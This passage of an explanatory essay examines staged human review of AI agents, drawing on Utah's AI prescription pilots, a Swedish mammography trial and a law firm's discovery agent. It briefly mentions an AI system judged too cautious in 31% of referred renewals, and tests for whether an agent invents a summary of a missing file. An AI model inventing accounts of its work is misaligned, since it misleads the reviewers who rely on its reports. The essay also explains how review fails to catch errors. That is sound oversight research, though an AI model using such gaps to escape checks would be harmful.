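The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They also thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

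The Utah Department of Commerce promises in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in the first stage before the second begins. But the contract sets no pass mark for the measures it lists, which include how often physicians agree, so it is unclear whether 91% agreement would be enough. If officials choose the pass mark after seeing the results, they can easily choose one that the system has already reached.

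In October, Utah approved a pilot that goes further by letting an AI write new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face and chooses among eight topical acne medicines.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
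| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
| Upper bound on errors if the first batch is clean | 1.2% | 3% |
| Upper bound if both batches are clean | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla's smaller batch is defensible because the most likely harm from the wrong acne cream is redness, dryness or peeling. An agent whose mistakes could cause a stroke should have to pass a much larger batch.

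The second stage also relies on harm developing slowly. If a physician finds a bad 90-day renewal a few days late, somebody can still phone the patient, but a privileged letter sent out in discovery can't be corrected that way.

The advocacy group Public Citizen objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026). This is true. With a 5% sample, 19 out of 20 bad renewals will go out without a physician seeing them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how rare bad renewals have become, which the earlier stages are supposed to establish.

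Michelle Mello of Stanford warns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. One of Doctronic's founders has already said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found it too cautious. That might well help patients, but the existing record comes from the more cautious version. The founders also hope to add some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, which a record on renewals wouldn't cover.

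### A trial before less review

Much stronger evidence for reducing review comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Half the women had the usual two readings. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and generally only the highest-scoring scans went to two radiologists. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readings, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown their reading workload falling by 44%.

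The trial randomly assigned women to either the new arrangement or the hospitals' existing practice. It could also detect cancers that every reader had missed, because a woman whose cancer is overlooked may develop symptoms and be diagnosed before her next screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that less reading had let more cancers through.

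Few organisations could run a trial like this for an agent. Suppose 10% of the firm's hand-prepared discovery responses contain a serious omission, and the partners hope the agent and a reviewer together would halve that. They would need about 430 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The Swedish trial also took five years from enrolling its first women in 2021 to reporting in full, and a vendor would have replaced the model behind an agent many times in that period. But several firms using the same version of an agent could pool their cases, and even a small firm can look for errors that surface later, as the trial did.

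### Limits on the work

An organisation can also restrict what the agent does, so that its mistakes matter less. Doctronic's system, for example, is not allowed to renew controlled drugs or injectables, change a dose or start a new treatment.

These limits are hard to draw correctly the first time. Several clinicians had reviewed the list of drugs before the pilot started, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo also proposes requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposes questions about bleeding before every refill and a physician visit at about day 90. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly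 raised concerns about several of these drugs. By November, the state had dropped two drugs from the list.

Garfield AI, a law firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised in England in 2025, combines limits of this kind with staged review. Its system helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It may not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for whatever it produces. The founders planned to check every output at first and later check only a sample, but the regulator's announcement did not specify a number of cases or an error rate that the firm had to reach before making that change.

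In discovery, the natural limit on the agent is work the firm can undo. The agent may search files, sort documents and write drafts, while a litigator decides what is privileged and sends the response. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of checkpoint "action gating" and suggest that the agent offer the person several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. But a checkpoint on actions, like auto mode's classifier, won't reveal that the agent failed to search a mailbox.

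Reviewing the plan before the agent starts helps with this. The litigator can check which mailboxes the agent will search and what assumptions the plan relies on, for example that every email copied to the client's in-house lawyer is privileged. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which is some evidence that people engage with plans. Mitchell and colleagues would also have the litigator write her own list of mailboxes before seeing the agent's. Somebody still has to compare the plan with the search log afterwards.

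### Limits on the reviewer

Reid and colleagues, in their Australian framework, warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Their remedy, described earlier, is to limit each reviewer's load and have the agents slow or pause when work exceeds the limit. At the firm, the agent could stop starting new drafts whenever two are waiting for the litigator. One objection is that managers will raise the limit as soon as a deadline approaches. The firm could make that harder by having the software enforce the limit and requiring written approval for any change from a partner who isn't responsible for the deadline.

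Limiting volume doesn't ensure that she reads well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest routinely planting errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, other work or retraining. The right response depends on why the reviewer missed the error, since a break helps a tired litigator but won't teach an employment lawyer about reinsurance. Employers could also watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

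The same method can test the agent. An employer can deliberately delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and see whether it reports the problem or invents a summary. The employer could also include a task that requires a mailbox that won't open.

Rotation and practice without the agent protect the reviewer's attention and skill, but they cost more. A litigator takes ten hours to prepare a set of discovery responses by hand, which comes to $2,000 at the firm's rates. Somebody also has to keep a list of any planted errors and remove those the reviewer misses before a draft goes out.

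Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data against them in performance reviews. Monitoring may also stop working once the results affect people's careers. An associate whose bonus depends on catching planted errors will learn to recognize them. A firm could reduce both problems by using the results only to set workloads and training.

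Most of these proposals come from research on automation and human attention, and a few are new. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them together on people supervising agents, so nobody knows how much using them all would raise a reviewer's catch rate.

### A clean record from missed errors

Staged release depends on people noticing the agent's early mistakes, but in the experiments described earlier, reviewers often missed more than half of them. An agent can therefore have a clean record because nobody saw its errors.

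If an agent makes a serious error in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, the chance that *n* cases look clean is

(1 − *ec*)ⁿ.

An agent that gets 5% of cases wrong has about an 8% chance of a clean record over 50 cases if its reviewer catches every error, and a 37% chance if she catches 39% of them. If she can't detect a certain kind of error, the record will show no errors of that kind, however many cases she reviews.

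Correcting an agent can make its track record more misleading. Suppose a firm's agent makes errors that reviewers can see in 4% of cases and errors they can't see in 3%. The firm corrects the agent so that it stops making the visible errors. Reviewers then find nothing wrong in the next 100 cases, and the partners reduce review even though the agent still makes hidden errors in 3% of cases.

Utah's pilot has a version of this problem. The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. That information includes pharmacy dispensing records, but not necessarily the notes of the patient's own doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, those notes might show that the patient has new kidney disease or that the doctor has stopped the drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a change, both the AI and the physician may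 approve the renewal, and their agreement counts as a success in the pilot.

The office considered requiring access to the full medical record or a telehealth appointment, but recommended encouraging patients to accept one of these instead, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also noted that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with limited information. These are good reasons not to turn patients away, but the state could still retrieve full records for a random sample of consenting patients to learn how often the missing information would have changed the decision.

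Doctronic's results also include a second review that could only raise its score. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. So the second physician overruled about two thirds of the objections, but the reported process included no second review of the approvals. If a second physician would have objected to just 5% of those, objections would have been raised to another 4.6% of all recommended renewals.

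The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is some reassurance that the AI isn't behaving unusually, but it can't reveal mistakes that the clinicians make too. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should do the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews in Nolla's pilot. Independent reviewers have less reason to approve a doubtful case, but they still can't see information missing from the file.

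The most direct check is to have someone do the same task without seeing the agent's answer, then compare the two answers. This finds omissions that a reader of the draft would miss. It takes as much human work as doing the task without the agent, so an organisation can do it only for a sample of tasks.

It takes less work to have two people review the same drafts separately. Suppose one litigator finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second found 6 of the 12 errors the first found, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. Since she found 10, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about four remain. If some errors are hard for both of them to find, more than four remain, and the method can't detect errors that neither could see.

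Planted errors give another estimate of the catch rate. If she finds 40% of them, the firm should assume that there are two and a half real errors for each one she found. Finally, the firm can wait for hidden errors to surface, as the Swedish trial did. This takes little effort, but it is slow and some errors never surface. After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents with Doctronic, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may not connect the decline with a prescription renewal.

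### The law firm's agent

The partners could combine these methods to introduce the agent to discovery.

The firm starts with 50 closed cases, after removing its final responses from the files so that the agent can't copy them. A litigator compares the agent's answers with those responses, without knowing which are which. Where they differ, either could be wrong. Suppose the agent missed a mailbox in three cases and misjudged privilege in four. The firm rewrites the agent's instructions and adds the program that compares the list of mailboxes with the search log. It then tests the agent on 50 new cases, because it has adjusted the agent to the first 50. Each round costs $30,000. If the agent makes no serious errors in the second round, its rate of serious errors is probably below 6%.

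The firm also tests the program by removing one mailbox from each of 60 old searches. If the program detects all 60 omissions, it probably misses fewer than 5% of such omissions. The test takes little staff time because no one has to read the results.

The agent then works on 60 live cases. The litigator writes her own list of mailboxes, compares it with the agent's plan and approves the search. The agent drafts the response but cannot send it. She repeats the search, decides every privilege question and reads the whole draft. This takes nine hours per case, only one hour less than doing the work by hand. In six randomly chosen cases, a colleague also prepares the response without seeing the agent's draft. These extra responses cost $12,000, about as much as the agent saves over the 60 cases.

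Even if all six of those cases matched, up to 39% of the agent's responses could contain something that only an independent attempt would reveal. The closed cases are better evidence on this point, because litigators had prepared every response in them without the agent.

If the 60 repeated searches turn up no missed mailbox, the agent probably misses one in fewer than 5% of cases, and the program fails to notice fewer than 5% of those omissions. The agent would then miss a mailbox without the program noticing in at most roughly 0.25% of cases. That is below the 1.2% at which repeating the search was worthwhile in the earlier calculation, so the litigator can now repeat it in only one case out of ten.

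She still reads every discovery draft because she certifies each response, so discovery never reaches the stage where people read only a sample, though contract summaries might. The firm should also write down in advance what would send the agent back to full review, such as one privileged letter in a batch marked for release, or a missed mailbox that the program didn't detect. If she catches fewer than half of the 20 errors planted each month, the firm lowers her limit and has a colleague recheck her drafts.

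Reviewing a case now takes about 3.6 hours on average. This saves $1,280 per case compared with preparing the response by hand, or $1,230 after the $50 cost of the program that checks the search log. The firm therefore recovers its $60,000 after about 50 more cases, not counting the price of the agent or the work of planting errors.

The live stage would take one litigator 90 working days, and the vendor might replace the model before she finished. Three litigators could do it in 30 working days, or the firm could pay to keep the tested version. If the firm accepts a new model every quarter and reruns 50 closed cases each time, it needs about 25 discovery cases a quarter to cover the cost of testing. A firm with fewer cases would save money by leaving discovery to its litigators.
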